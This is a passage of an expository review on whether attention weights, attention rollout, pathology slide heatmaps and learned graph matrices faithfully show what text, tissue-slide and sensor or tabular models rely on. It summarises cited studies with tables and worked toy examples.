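The test does not distinguish a tiny change in confidence from a large one, and its result can depend on how the experimenter removes the word. In the toy review, raw attention fails the test if the experimenter deletes "film" but passes if they replace its vector with zeros, and neither result fully describes the word's role. The results differ because only deletion moves weight to "superb".

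Attention times gradient also does well on ordinary deletion tests. In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) applied it to BERT text classifiers. They set negative gradients to zero, averaged the products over all layers and heads, and scored each word by the value for the classification marker, the token from which BERT predicts the label. The table gives comprehensiveness scores, where higher is better.

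| Ranking | Sentences from film reviews (SST-2) | Film reviews (IMDb) | News topics (AG News) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Raw attention | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
| Attention × positive gradient | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

SHAP estimates Shapley values by masking many combinations of words. Attention times gradient performed about as well as SHAP overall and needed only one forward and one backward pass through the model. Raw attention was clearly better than a random ranking, so the weights contain some information about which words matter. This version of attention times gradient discards negative gradients, so it can't identify words that count against a label. Like gradients alone, any version also works less well when a classifier is nearly certain.

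### Positions that no longer stand for words

An encoder mixes information between positions, so a large weight on the vector for "film" may be a weight on information from "superb". According to *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019), this mixing is heavy in transformers, and the original word becomes harder to recover from a vector in later layers.

*Attention rollout* tries to trace the weights back to the words. It averages the attention matrix A over the heads of each layer, mixes in the identity matrix I, and multiplies the results for all L layers:

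Â = 0.5 × A + 0.5 × I

rollout = Â_L × … × Â_2 × Â_1

The identity matrix represents the bypass connection, which carries each position's vector around the attention step and adds it to the result. Suppose the toy classifier has an earlier attention layer in which "film" gives 0.2 of its weight to itself and 0.8 to "superb", while the other positions attend almost entirely to themselves. Averaging these weights with the identity matrix makes the vector at "film" count as 0.6 "film" and 0.4 "superb". The final attention weights were 0.6 for "film", 0.3 for "superb" and 0.1 for "overlong", so "superb" now receives 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.54, while "film" receives 0.36 and "overlong" 0.10.

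*Attention flow* treats the same weights as pipe capacities, so a route can carry no more than its narrowest pipe allows. The route to "superb" through "film" carries 0.4 and the direct route carries 0.3, so "superb" gets a total of 0.7, compared with 0.6 for "film" and 0.1 for "overlong". *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced both rollout and flow, and found that they agreed with gradients and with the effects of blanking out words better than raw attention did.

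These methods correct only for the mixing. They ignore the vectors, so a sink with a tiny vector still counts at its full weight. They also ignore the non-linear layers between the attention steps. The factor of 0.5 is a convention, and the bypass carries much more than half when a layer adds a short vector to a long one. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses "influence" to mean propagation within the rollout calculation, not the exact changes in the model's vectors.

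Rollout also gives the same map whichever class the model predicts, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out. In the transformers that Liu and colleagues tested, rollout had a violation rate of 43.4% and a comprehensiveness of only 0.073, compared with 0.136 for raw attention. Attention flow takes too much computation to be a good alternative for large language models, according to *AtMan* (2023).

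### Redundant evidence and redundant weights

Deleting a word can make little difference even if it has a large weight and a relevant vector. For example, suppose the words in the review "superb wonderful film" have attention weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. "Superb" and "wonderful" each have a word score of 3.0, and "film" has 0.2 as before. The probability of "positive" is 0.938. Deleting "superb" lowers it only to 0.924, because "wonderful" then gets most of the weight. Deleting both words lowers it to 0.550.

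Attention times gradient divides the credit equally between the two words here, but doesn't show that either could replace the other. Shapley values handle redundancy more systematically, by averaging the effect of adding a word to every possible combination of the other words. The number of combinations doubles with each additional word, and a text of 15 words has 32,768. Eggen and colleagues calculated exact values only for texts of up to 15 tokens and sampled combinations for longer ones. Shapley values still give only one number per word, so they don't show which words are interchangeable.

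Different attention weights can also give the same output. *On Identifiability in Transformers* proves that infinitely many sets of weights do so when a text has more positions than a head's vectors have dimensions. The alternative weights of 0, 0.48 and 0.52 for the toy review are a small example. The paper proposes "effective attention", which subtracts the part of the weights that cancels out. If each word's vector in the toy review is its word score, the effective weights are about 0.02 for "film", 0.27 for "superb" and −0.09 for "overlong", which account for the score much better. But effective attention describes one head at a time and doesn't trace how earlier layers mixed the words.

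### Attention patterns that predict behaviour without causing it

With many heads and layers, a transformer may have several ways to reach the same answer. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) studied this in 270 small transformers that classified sequences of up to 40 brackets. Each training sequence either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, like "(())()", or met neither condition. A model could therefore learn to count brackets or to check their nesting. Sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers but aren't properly nested, show which rule it learned.

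All the models were at least 99% accurate on ordinary sequences. On the unseen kind, 24% of the models accepted every sequence, as the counting rule requires, and about 10% rejected at least 90% of the sequences, as the nesting rule requires. The rest fell in between.

Li and colleagues looked for a sign of the nesting rule in the attention weights on ordinary sequences. A position violates the rule if more brackets have closed than opened by that point. In some heads, the attention weights cleanly separated violating positions from the others. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the unseen sequences. Of all the models that rejected more than half, 68% had such a head.

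When the researchers had already seen other models with the same training settings, the settings were better than the heads at predicting whether a model followed the nesting rule. A ranking based on the settings placed a randomly chosen model that follows the rule above one that doesn't 95% of the time, compared with 85% for a ranking based on the heads. For a combination of depth and regularisation that the researchers had held out, the settings did little better than chance (54%), while the heads still had some predictive value (73%).

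The researchers then replaced all the attention weights with uniform ones. Models with heads that always favoured violating positions became worse at rejecting badly nested sequences, as one would expect if they relied on those heads. Other heads switched between violating and non-violating positions depending on the last bracket, and models with these heads became better at rejecting such sequences. The switching heads were a sign that a model had learned the nesting rule, but their attention pattern interfered with applying it.

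The change lowered accuracy on ordinary sequences by only 0.6% on average. A researcher who tested only those sequences would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered. Li and colleagues suggest that the models have backup mechanisms that compensate on familiar inputs but are unreliable on unfamiliar ones.

Attention also predicted behaviour without much affecting it in 79 language models that turned English sentences into questions. Heads that attended to the main clause's auxiliary verb predicted which grammatical rule a model would follow on new sentences, with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.85. Disabling these heads' attention patterns changed the models' behaviour by less than one percentage point on average.

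An attention pattern can therefore be good evidence about what a model has learned even if the model doesn't rely on that pattern. Li and colleagues could show this because they had many models to compare and knew the possible rules in advance. Someone looking at one heatmap from one classifier usually has neither advantage.

### Increasing attention directly

If attention to a word determined how much a language model used it, increasing that attention should change the model's behaviour. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) increased attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation, which they suspected help a model carry information across a sentence. They added a constant to these tokens' attention scores before the softmax in every head and layer. The highest setting raised attention to the tokens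 by 16% to 24%.

GPT-2 and a LLaMA model with about one billion parameters showed no significant improvement. A LLaMA model with three billion got worse by up to 5 percentage points, though in only two runs. OPT-1.3B improved by an average of 1.6 points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and got slightly worse at longer ones, so the net effect was about zero.

OPT-1.3B did rely on the prepositions themselves. Replacing them with line breaks lowered the probability of a later target word by 0.064 to 0.095, and at 16 of 21 distances the drop was larger than when random content words were replaced. Dangal and Shakya conclude that such tokens contribute through the information in their vectors, not through how much attention they receive.

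The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The increase was small in absolute terms, for example from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B. Dangal and Shakya confirmed it only at a distance of 5 tokens, though most of the distances they tested were longer. The trained weights may also have been close to the best ones already, in which case raising them wouldn't help even if the model depended on them. Eggen and colleagues object more generally that changing attention without retraining puts a model in a state that training would never have produced. The results do show that increasing a word's attention weight isn't enough to make a model use it better.

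### Explanations learned from attention

All the corrections so far use a fixed formula. Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, instead trained a small neural network, ExpNet, to turn BERT's attention weights into importance scores. For each token, ExpNet receives the attention weights to and from the classification marker in each of the last layer's 12 heads, 24 numbers in all. It learns to predict whether people would mark the token as a reason for the label. For two of the three datasets, a language model supplied most of the training marks, but people marked the test examples.

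Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks at a time and tested it on the third. The table gives F1 scores for agreement with the human marks.

| Method | Sentiment (SST-2) | Grammatical errors (CoLA) | Hate speech (HateXplain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Raw attention | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Attention rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| Best of 12 existing methods | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
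| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

ExpNet came closest to people's judgments on all three tasks. On grammatical errors, beating the 12 existing methods means little, because they all did worse than random marking. Attention weights evidently contain information that helps predict which words people consider important.

This result is about plausibility, meaning how well ExpNet's highlights agree with people's. Mihaila defends this measure by pointing to the weaknesses of deletion tests, but it can't replace a test of what BERT used. ExpNet learned only from examples that BERT had classified correctly, and it was rewarded for marking the words a person would mark. If BERT reached a correct label through an accidental clue, ExpNet would still have been trained to highlight the words a person would choose.

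Attention maps can also be useful to another model without being faithful. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) built importance maps from trained translation models into the attention of smaller student models. Attention-derived maps were among those that improved the students' translations most, ahead of several gradient methods. But the maps were calculated with the finished translation available, so they gave the students information about the answer. Maps that a separate transformer could reproduce more accurately also helped the students more. The improvement may therefore partly reflect how easily a transformer can use a map rather than how accurately the map describes the original model.

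## Do attention maps show the evidence behind a tissue-slide classification?

A tissue-slide classifier is trained with one label per slide, though each slide contains thousands of patches. *xMIL* (Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues, 2024) used four datasets that averaged 10,454 patches per slide. Having pathologists mark the diseased patches is usually too expensive, so developers train on the slide's label alone, using attention pooling or a small transformer. The trained model then provides a weight for every patch without extra work, and most studies that explain such models display these weights.

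If the weights of 10,000 patches sum to 1, the average weight is 0.0001, so the raw numbers would be invisible on a colour scale. Developers therefore stretch them within each slide:

a′ = (a − a_min) / (a_max − a_min)

The patch with the largest weight always gets the value 1 and the warmest colour, whether its weight is half of the slide's total attention or a thousandth.

Researchers then ask pathologists whether the warm regions make sense. In *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026), for example, pathologists confirmed that the maps were "qualitatively consistent with tumor-relevant regions", which the paper presents only as qualitative evidence. According to *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues, 2026), researchers widely use heatmaps to validate models and discover biomarkers (here, tissue features that indicate something such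 as a mutation or a patient's prognosis), but hardly anyone has investigated whether the maps are valid. Both uses assume that the warm patches are the ones the model relied on.

### Keeping or removing the warmest patches

Li and Su (2026), in *GCE-MIL*, tested this assumption on nine MIL models and nine datasets. They kept only the highest-ranked patches or removed only those patches, and recorded how performance changed. Four of the datasets are classification tasks scored by macro-F1, the average of the per-class F1 scores. The other five are survival tasks scored by the C-index, the share of comparable patient pairs that the model ranks correctly by risk. Li and Su describe the averages that combine the two kinds of task as changes in macro-F1.

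| Patches selected | Change when only these are kept | Change when these are removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.180 | +0.001 |
| Highest attention | −0.078 | −0.033 |
| Highest gradient saliency | −0.063 | −0.042 |

Attention selects patches clearly better than random choice does, but the most attended patches are not sufficient for the classification and mostly not necessary for it. Either result alone could occur even if the classifier relied on those patches, but neither of the likely explanations accounts for both. If a large tumour contains more evidence than the classifier needs, removing the most attended patches might change little, but those patches should then be enough on their own. If the classifier also needs the surrounding tissue, the patches might not be enough on their own, but removing them should then make the classification much worse.

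Plain attention pooling with a linear output layer shows how a map can do badly on both tests. As with the words of the toy review, let a patch's score be the score the whole slide would get if that patch had all the weight. Suppose the highlighted patches hold a share w of the attention and have a weighted average score of s, while the remaining patches average r. Then

score of the full slide = w × s + (1 − w) × r

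The classifier's score is s when only the highlighted patches are kept and r when they are removed. If the highlighted patches hold a share w = 0.3 of the attention, with s = 2 and r = −0.5, the full slide scores 0.25. Keeping only those patches changes the score by 1.75, while removing them changes it by 0.75. Keeping causes the larger change whenever the highlighted patches hold less than half of the attention. This can easily happen when thousands of other patches share the rest, and the stretched colour scale hides it.

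The same arithmetic limits Li and Su's result. The full score always lies between s and r, so in a two-class model of this kind a slide can't lose its correct label in both tests, and the two losses would have to come from different slides. Transformers and tasks with more classes don't have this restriction, but the averages don't show how often a single map failed both ways.

The exact sizes are also uncertain. Li and Su define a second measure, "complement degradation", as the loss of performance after removal. They report an average of 0.107 for attention over the nine datasets, but by their definitions it should equal the 0.033 in the table. Raw attention does worse than gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion (which hides parts of the input and measures the effect) on both measures, so the ranking of the methods is more certain than the values. As a remedy, Li and Su propose GCE-MIL,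 which trains a model to select better evidence. *CAR-MIL* (2026) uses counterfactuals to regularise attention during training.

### Several sets of sufficient evidence

Li and Su also asked whether more than one set of patches could support a slide's prediction. They used BRACS, a breast tissue dataset with seven lesion types, and a standard attention-pooling model. A subset counted as sufficient if the model still predicted the same class from it and the probability fell by no more than 0.05. They searched recursively for several sufficient subsets with no patches in common.

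With subsets of eight patches, 72.67% of the validation slides had at least two separate sufficient subsets, and about half had at least three. When the subsets were chosen at random, only 0.38% of slides had two. The 72.67% figure fell to 51% for subsets of 16 patches and 29% for subsets of 32, presumably in part because larger subsets use up a slide's informative patches faster.

A slide might have two small lesions, A and B, either of which is enough for the diagnosis. An attention ranking puts all the patches in a single order, so if A's patches get slightly larger weights, a map of the top eight shows A and leaves out B. If retraining gives B's patches the larger weights, the map shows B instead. Both maps show real evidence, and neither ranking is uniquely correct. A map with four patches from each lesion might not preserve the prediction if the model can recognise a lesion only from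 most of its patches.

Some of the disagreement between maps may therefore be harmless. Li and Su measured how much the highlighted patches overlapped between runs with different random seeds, dividing the number of patches in both selections by the number in either. The result for attention was 0.329, which means that two selections of the same size share about half their patches. Some of the other patches may be alternative evidence and some may be noise, but we can't tell which are which from the overlap alone.

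Redundancy also makes necessity tests misleading, as it did with "superb" and "wonderful" in the film review. Removing lesion A leaves lesion B to support the prediction, so a perfectly faithful map of A would fail the usual test. On BRACS, removing the first subset of eight patches that was sufficient for the prediction lowered the model's output by only about 0.08 on average.

The small loss of 0.033 after removing the most attended patches is thus weak evidence against attention, at least on slides like these. The loss of 0.078 when only those patches remain is stronger evidence, because redundancy should make it easier to find a set of patches sufficient for the classification.

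When Li and Su took subsets from the top of the attention ranking on BRACS instead of searching for them, 70.89% of slides still had at least two sufficient subsets of eight. The average fall in probability was larger, at 0.077 compared with 0.018 for the search. For this model, attention often points to enough evidence to reproduce the prediction, but a reader who takes the warmest region to be the only evidence will often be wrong.

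### Warm regions in healthy tissue

In *DTFD-MIL*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2022) trained a standard attention model on CAMELYON16, a set of lymph node slides, some with breast cancer metastases. They compared its heatmaps with the tumour outlines on parts of five slides. The heatmaps of tumour-free slides always had strongly highlighted regions.

The stretched colour scale is part of the reason. Another part is that an attention weight is a patch's share in the slide's average, not the probability that the patch contains tumour.

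Zhang and colleagues therefore derived a tumour probability for each patch from the same trained model. With attention pooling and a linear output layer, their formula multiplies each patch's attention weight by its score for a class, as in the last column of the toy review's table. Softmax then converts the results for the two classes into probabilities. A heavily weighted patch that favours neither class gets a probability near 0.5. In the tumour-free slides, most of the falsely highlighted regions disappeared. However, this comparison was by eye, and Zhang and colleagues did not display patches with values around 0.5, which makes the new maps look cleaner.

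*Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference* (Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether a highlighted patch differs from normal tissue by more than noise would explain. For each highlighted patch, the method finds the three most similar patches in a reference set from healthy slides and picks the most central one. It then tests whether the highlighted patch and the chosen reference patch have the same underlying signal.

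An ordinary significance test is invalid here because the data determine which patch is tested and what it is compared with. Selective inference corrects for this by calculating the p-value only over data that would have led to the same choices. The correction matters most when the selection is strict. In a simulation that selected only patches above the 99.99th percentile of attention for normal data, a test that ignored the selection produced far too many false positives.

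On CAMELYON16, Hashimoto and colleagues tested patches whose unnormalised attention scores were above a threshold. Among patches from separate healthy slides, 5% exceeded that threshold.

| Slides | Highlighted patches tested | Significantly different from normal tissue |
|---|---|---|
| 9 with large metastases | 1,962 | 57.0% |
| 30 without tumour | 297 | 3.7% |

The 3.7% is close to the 5% false-alarm rate that the test allows. In the tumour slides, the test couldn't distinguish 43% of the highlighted patches from similar healthy tissue, although some of these patches may contain tumour that the test lacked the power to detect.

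The tumour slides also had more highlighted patches, about 218 each compared with about 10 for the healthy slides. A fixed threshold on the raw scores can therefore separate the two kinds of slide, unlike the usual colour scale, which is rescaled for each slide.

A significant result does not show whether the patch influenced the prediction. A fold in the tissue or a pen mark would also differ from normal tissue. A classifier might also rely on a patch that looks entirely normal. That would be a serious fault, and a faithful map should highlight the patch. Hashimoto and colleagues test what the highlighted tissue is like, which helps someone searching for disease more than someone checking the model.

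### Attention against other ways of ranking patches

Hense and colleagues compared attention with other ways of ranking patches by removing patches from correctly classified slides, starting with the highest-ranked. They measured the area under the curve of the model's prediction score as patches were removed. A lower area means a more faithful ranking, and an area near 1 means the score stayed high until almost all the patches were gone. Their own method, xMIL-LRP, adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to slides and treats the attention weights as constants. For attention pooling with a linear output layer, this again comes to each patch's weight times its score. Another method ranks each patch by the model's prediction when given that patch alone. In the table, "attention" means raw weights for the attention-pooling model and attention rollout for the transformer.

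| Task and model | Random | Attention | One patch at a time | xMIL-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metastases (CAMELYON16), attention pooling | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Metastases (CAMELYON16), transformer | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Lung cancer subtype, attention pooling | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Lung cancer subtype, transformer | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| HPV infection, attention pooling | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
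| HPV infection, transformer | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| TP53 mutation, attention pooling | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| TP53 mutation, transformer | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.24 |

Hense and colleagues conclude that attention isn't faithful outside the simple task of detecting tumours. That slightly understates the TP53 results, where attention did much better than a random order and, in the transformer, also better than the one-patch method. But xMIL-LRP had the lowest area in every row, often by a wide margin, so attention missed much of what these models used. For HPV infection, attention was barely better than a random order.

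The results varied widely between slides, which the averages don't show. For attention pooling on CAMELYON16, the attention areas had a standard deviation of 0.46. If the areas lie between 0 and 1 and average 0.65, the largest possible standard deviation is about 0.48, so nearly all slides must have had areas close to 0 or 1. Attention evidently ranked the patches very well on some slides and very poorly on others, and someone looking at a single map can't tell whether its ranking is good.

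Li and Su found smaller differences between methods. Keeping the top patches gave an average score of 0.640 for attention, 0.662 for integrated gradients and 0.668 for occlusion, which took 8.7 times as long. But in Hense and colleagues' transformers, integrated gradients did no better than a random order on three of the four tasks. A method that beats attention on one model may not beat it on another.

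One problem with attention is that it has no sign, so it can't separate evidence for a label from evidence against it. To isolate this problem, Hense and colleagues built a task from collections of handwritten digits. A collection was labelled positive if it had more distinct digits from 4, 6 and 8 than from 5, 7 and 9. The attention-pooling model learned this almost perfectly. The researchers then scored how well each explanation method ranked the supporting digits at the top and the opposing digits at the bottom. Attention got 0.45, compared with 0.42 for random scores and 0.91 for xMIL-LRP.

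Signed scores helped explain one error, in which the model wrongly predicted that a head and neck tumour was HPV-negative. The xMIL-LRP map showed evidence for HPV infection along the tumour's border and stronger evidence against it inside. A pathologist found a higher density of lymphocytes, a type of immune cell, at the border, which is a known but inconsistent feature of HPV-positive tumours. The attention map didn't separate the two regions and couldn't explain the negative prediction. The one-patch method did no better, giving every patch a score between 0.95 and 0.97 even though the prediction for the whole slide was close to 0. The model apparently behaves quite differently when it receives a single patch.

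### When the map does find the tumour

Attention often locates tumours well. In *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology*, Sun, Tessier and colleagues (2025) checked the 20 patches their model ranked highest in each slide. On CAMELYON16, 87.1% of these patches lay inside the tumour, and on PANDA, a dataset of prostate tissue, 85.3% did. Most tumour slides in CAMELYON16 contain only a small area of tumour, so the first figure is far above chance. The model was given only slide labels to learn from.

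A pathologist can use an attention map to decide where to look first. Because the pathologist then judges the tissue directly, the map is useful for this as long as it locates the disease correctly, even if it misrepresents how the classifier reached its answer.

Sun and colleagues' model also links attention to prediction more closely than most. Attention selects the top patches, and a second part of the model predicts from those patches alone. Sun and colleagues warn that in ordinary MIL models, patches with low attention can still contribute substantially to the prediction. They attribute this to non-linear steps in the network, but it can happen without such steps, since thousands of small weights may add up to most of the total attention.

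An attention map's overlap with the tumour is also a poor guide to how well the model classifies slides. Li and Su compared attention maps with pathologists' outlines on CAMELYON16 using the Dice score, which is 1 for perfect overlap and 0 for none. Attention pooling scored 0.421 and the transformer TransMIL only 0.103. But when Hense and colleagues trained the same two kinds of model on this dataset, TransMIL was slightly better at telling tumour slides from healthy ones. Its attention map may therefore not show which parts of the slide it relies on.

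A pathologist who approves an attention map knows where the tumour is, but not what the classifier used. In lung cancer subtyping, every slide contains a tumour, so a map that highlights the tumour would look equally sensible whichever subtype the model predicted. When the model predicts a TP53 mutation, pathologists may have no known visual pattern to compare the map with. Agreement with pathologists is therefore easiest to get for tumour detection, where people already know the answer, and hardest where researchers hope to discover something new.

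Even in tumour detection, an attention map that matches a pathologist's judgement can be misleading. *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* describes HIPPO, a method that modifies the patches in a slide and records how the prediction changes. Attention models trained to detect breast cancer metastases sometimes missed small tumours, and tissue that contained no tumour could lead them to wrong predictions. Their attention maps often highlighted regions that didn't directly influence the prediction. A pathologist could have approved such a region because it contained tumour, and only changing the tissue would have shown that the prediction didn't depend on it.

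## Does a learned adjacency matrix show which relations a model uses?

Nobody can check an edge between two sensors, or between two columns of a table, by looking at it, as a pathologist can check a highlighted patch for tumour. Readers may also draw three separate claims from a picture of a learned graph, and each can be true while the others are false.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The edges exist in the data | Compare the learned graph with a known one, usually in simulated data |
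| The model's output depends on the matrix | Replace the whole matrix in the trained model and measure the change in output |
| The strongest edges matter most to the output | Remove edges in order of strength and compare with a random order |

Suppose a fault classifier has learned a strong edge from a coolant valve to a reactor thermometer. The valve does affect the thermometer, so the relation exists in the data. But the classifier may recognise every fault from the thermometer's own readings, so that replacing the matrix would not change its output. Alternatively, the output may depend heavily on the matrix, but mostly through a weaker edge that carries a much larger value.

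### Edges that look sensible

Kovalenko and colleagues defended the learned graph of their chemical-plant classifier by comparing it with the plant's diagram. They limited each sensor to three edges and examined two sensors that record coolant flow. The reactor's coolant sensor had edges to the reactor's temperature and pressure and to the pressure in a connected tank. The condenser's coolant sensor had edges to the reactor's temperature and pressure and to a temperature at the separator. Kovalenko and colleagues describe these edges as "logical" and as proof that the method can find hidden dependencies.

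However, the plant returns uncondensed gas from the condenser to the reactor, so some chain of pipes connects most of its parts, and an engineer could also justify many edges that training did not choose. Kovalenko and colleagues also found edges that don't match the diagram, and they suggest that a diagram can't show every hidden dependency. If edges that match the diagram count as support for the method, and edges that don't are taken as hidden dependencies, then no learned graph could count against it.

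They trained the same model five times and got noticeably different matrices. Each sensor's total edge weight stayed similar, which they take as confirmation that the model learns how the sensors interact. But different edges can add up to the same total. If a sensor's edges to the thermometer and the pressure gauge are 0.9 and 0.1 in one run and 0.1 and 0.9 in another, its total is unchanged, but a drawing of the strongest edges would show different links.

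Their best evidence comes from moving the trained matrices into a much smaller model, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did with attention weights. With the learned matrices, the small model detected 77% to 79% of faulty states, compared with 75% with a matrix of correlations between sensors, and it raised fewer false alarms. This comparison is fairer than the one between the full models because all versions of the small model had 4,557 parameters. Among the full models, the correlation version had only about a twelfth as many parameters as the others.

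The learned matrices therefore contain information useful for recognising faults, but the correlation matrix may have been a weak baseline. Kovalenko and colleagues removed all correlations below 0.3. If they applied that limit to signed values, they also removed strong negative correlations, such as one between coolant flow and temperature. They never replaced the matrix inside the trained classifier, so the study doesn't show how much that classifier's output depends on it.

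Developers of models for tabular data have also relied mostly on pictures. Of the nine models Dubbeldam and colleagues reviewed, only FT-Transformer came with a numerical check, a rank correlation between its attention map and integrated gradients, and that check covers the importance of single columns, not the links between them. The developers of SAINT, another model for tables, showed its attention map for images of handwritten digits and said that the map resembled the image. Two other models came with pictures from simulated tables, but the inputs in those tables were independent of each other and linked only to the target, so there was no graph among the inputs to find.

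### Recovering a known graph

Dubbeldam and colleagues simulated tables whose graphs they knew. Each table had ten variables, and they picked one at random as the target. An edge between two variables means they remain related when all the other variables are known. In a chain x₀–x₁–x₂, for example, x₀ and x₂ are correlated but have no edge, because x₀ adds no information about x₂ once x₁ is known. Three tables had only linear relations with normally distributed noise. In the other three, each variable was a non-linear function of up to three others, plus noise.

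They trained four models on 1,000 to 4,000 rows to predict the target from the other nine variables. To get one graph from an attention model, they ignored each variable's attention to itself, divided every row of each map by its largest entry, and averaged the maps over test rows, layers and heads. They scored each graph by the ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true edge has a larger weight than a randomly chosen pair without an edge. Guessing gives 0.5. For comparison, they ran BDgraph, a statistical method for estimating such graphs. The table gives the scores with 4,000 training rows.

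| Simulated table | FT-Transformer | FiGNN | INCE | T2G-Former | BDgraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear 1 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Linear 2 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.98 |
| Linear 3 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| Non-linear 1 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Non-linear 2 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Non-linear 3 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

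The four neural models averaged 0.51. Their scores stayed near chance with up to 100,000 rows of data, in a test on two of the six tables with default settings. BDgraph was almost perfect on the linear tables, which fit its assumptions, and scored higher than the neural models on two of the three non-linear tables.

The average hides some variation. FT-Transformer scored 0.71 on one non-linear table and 0.37 on another, and repeated training runs on the same table differed by only about 0.05. Its attention maps were therefore fairly stable, but what they consistently picked out was not the graph. (FiGNN's low scores may have a simpler cause. It has no node for the target, so Dubbeldam and colleagues gave all the target's edges a weight of zero.)

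These results are strong evidence against treating such a map as a description of the data, but much weaker evidence about what the models use. In the linear tables, the best prediction is a weighted sum of the variables linked to the target, and once those are known, links among the other variables don't improve it. Only 9 of the 45 pairs of variables include the target. A model could therefore predict perfectly, and its map could accurately describe its computation, even if the map misrepresented how most of the other 36 pairs are related in the data.

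A model could predict well with a poor graph. On the second non-linear table, FiGNN had the worst graph, with a score of 0.33, but explained 86% of the variation in the target. BDgraph had a graph score of 0.79 and explained 80%.

Dubbeldam and colleagues also retrained the models with every false edge blocked. Three of the four generally predicted better, mostly when data were scarce. The largest gains were on the first non-linear table when it had 1,000 rows, where the explained variation rose from 62% to 69% for INCE and from 61% to 70% for T2G-Former. With 4,000 rows, the gains on that table shrank to about two points or less. FiGNN gained nothing overall, possibly because it pools all the nodes before predicting, whereas the others read the prediction from a node for the target. T2G-Former gained less when the researchers changed it to pool its nodes.

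They conclude that models should learn the true graph because it improves predictions. But predictions may have improved only because blocking the false edges also tells the model which variables are directly linked to the target. Because each model was trained from scratch, the experiment doesn't show whether the unrestricted models relied on their false edges. All the tasks were regression, so the models predicted numbers rather than classes.

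Manenti, Zambon and Alippi (2024), in *Learning Latent Graph Structures and their Uncertainty*, prove that training a model to predict accurately doesn't guarantee that it learns the true graph, even when it can represent that graph. One reason is that the model can encode the absent edges instead. If a node's output is the sum of the values of the nodes linked to it, a model can get the same number by adding up all the values and subtracting those of the unlinked nodes. Its predictions would be perfect, but its matrix would contain every absent edge and none of the real ones.

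Another reason applies when links are active only some of the time. Suppose a link is active 75% of the time. A model trained to minimise its average absolute error should predict the median outcome, which is the outcome with the link active. The best prediction would be the same at 95%, so minimising this error doesn't distinguish the two cases.

Manenti and colleagues also prove that the graph can be recovered if training compares the model's whole output distribution with the real one. The proof requires the rest of the model to match the real process, and different graphs to give different outputs for at least some inputs. A single class label can't meet the last condition, because even ten nodes allow about 35 trillion undirected graphs, far more than any classifier has labels. The guarantee therefore doesn't extend to ordinary classification.

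### Does the output depend on the matrix?

Most experiments on this question train one model with the learned graph and another without it. *StackVAE-G*, by Li, Hu and colleagues (2022), detects faults in servers and spacecraft by reconstructing normal sensor signals and flagging large errors. It mixes each signal's vector half and half with those of its neighbours in a learned graph. The table gives F1 scores with the graph, without it, and with a fixed graph estimated beforehand by regression.

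| Dataset | Learned graph | No graph | Fixed graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 0.955 | 0.954 | 0.954 |
| Soil-moisture satellite | 0.916 | 0.913 | 0.912 |
| Mars rover | 0.955 | 0.945 | 0.864 |

The learned graph improves detection only slightly, but the trained detector may still use it. In the rover result, detection was much worse with the fixed graph than with no graph, which shows that a matrix can affect the output without being useful.

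The heatmap of the learned graph looks convincing, with similar signals grouped together, largely because a separate term in the training objective rewards the matrix for predicting each signal from its neighbours. Li and colleagues found the matrix "completely uninterpretable" without that term. The term makes the matrix describe the data better, but it doesn't make the detector use the matrix more.

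Other comparisons favour learned graphs. In *Brain Connectivity Network Structure Learning For Brain Disorder Diagnosis* (2025), a classifier did better on every task with a learned graph than with fixed graphs of correlations or of transfer entropy, a measure of how much one signal helps to predict another. *OpenGSL* (2023), a benchmark of methods that learn graphs, reports that learned graphs often improve other models. They even helped two simple methods that use the graph but not the nodes' features, so the graphs must contain information about the classes, perhaps because training on class labels tends to link nodes of the same class.

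The improvement may also come from the pretrained node vectors that many methods use to build the graph. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separated the two effects in *Rethinking Structure Learning For Graph Neural Networks* and found that the pretrained vectors improved performance, while learning the graph added nothing in most cases.

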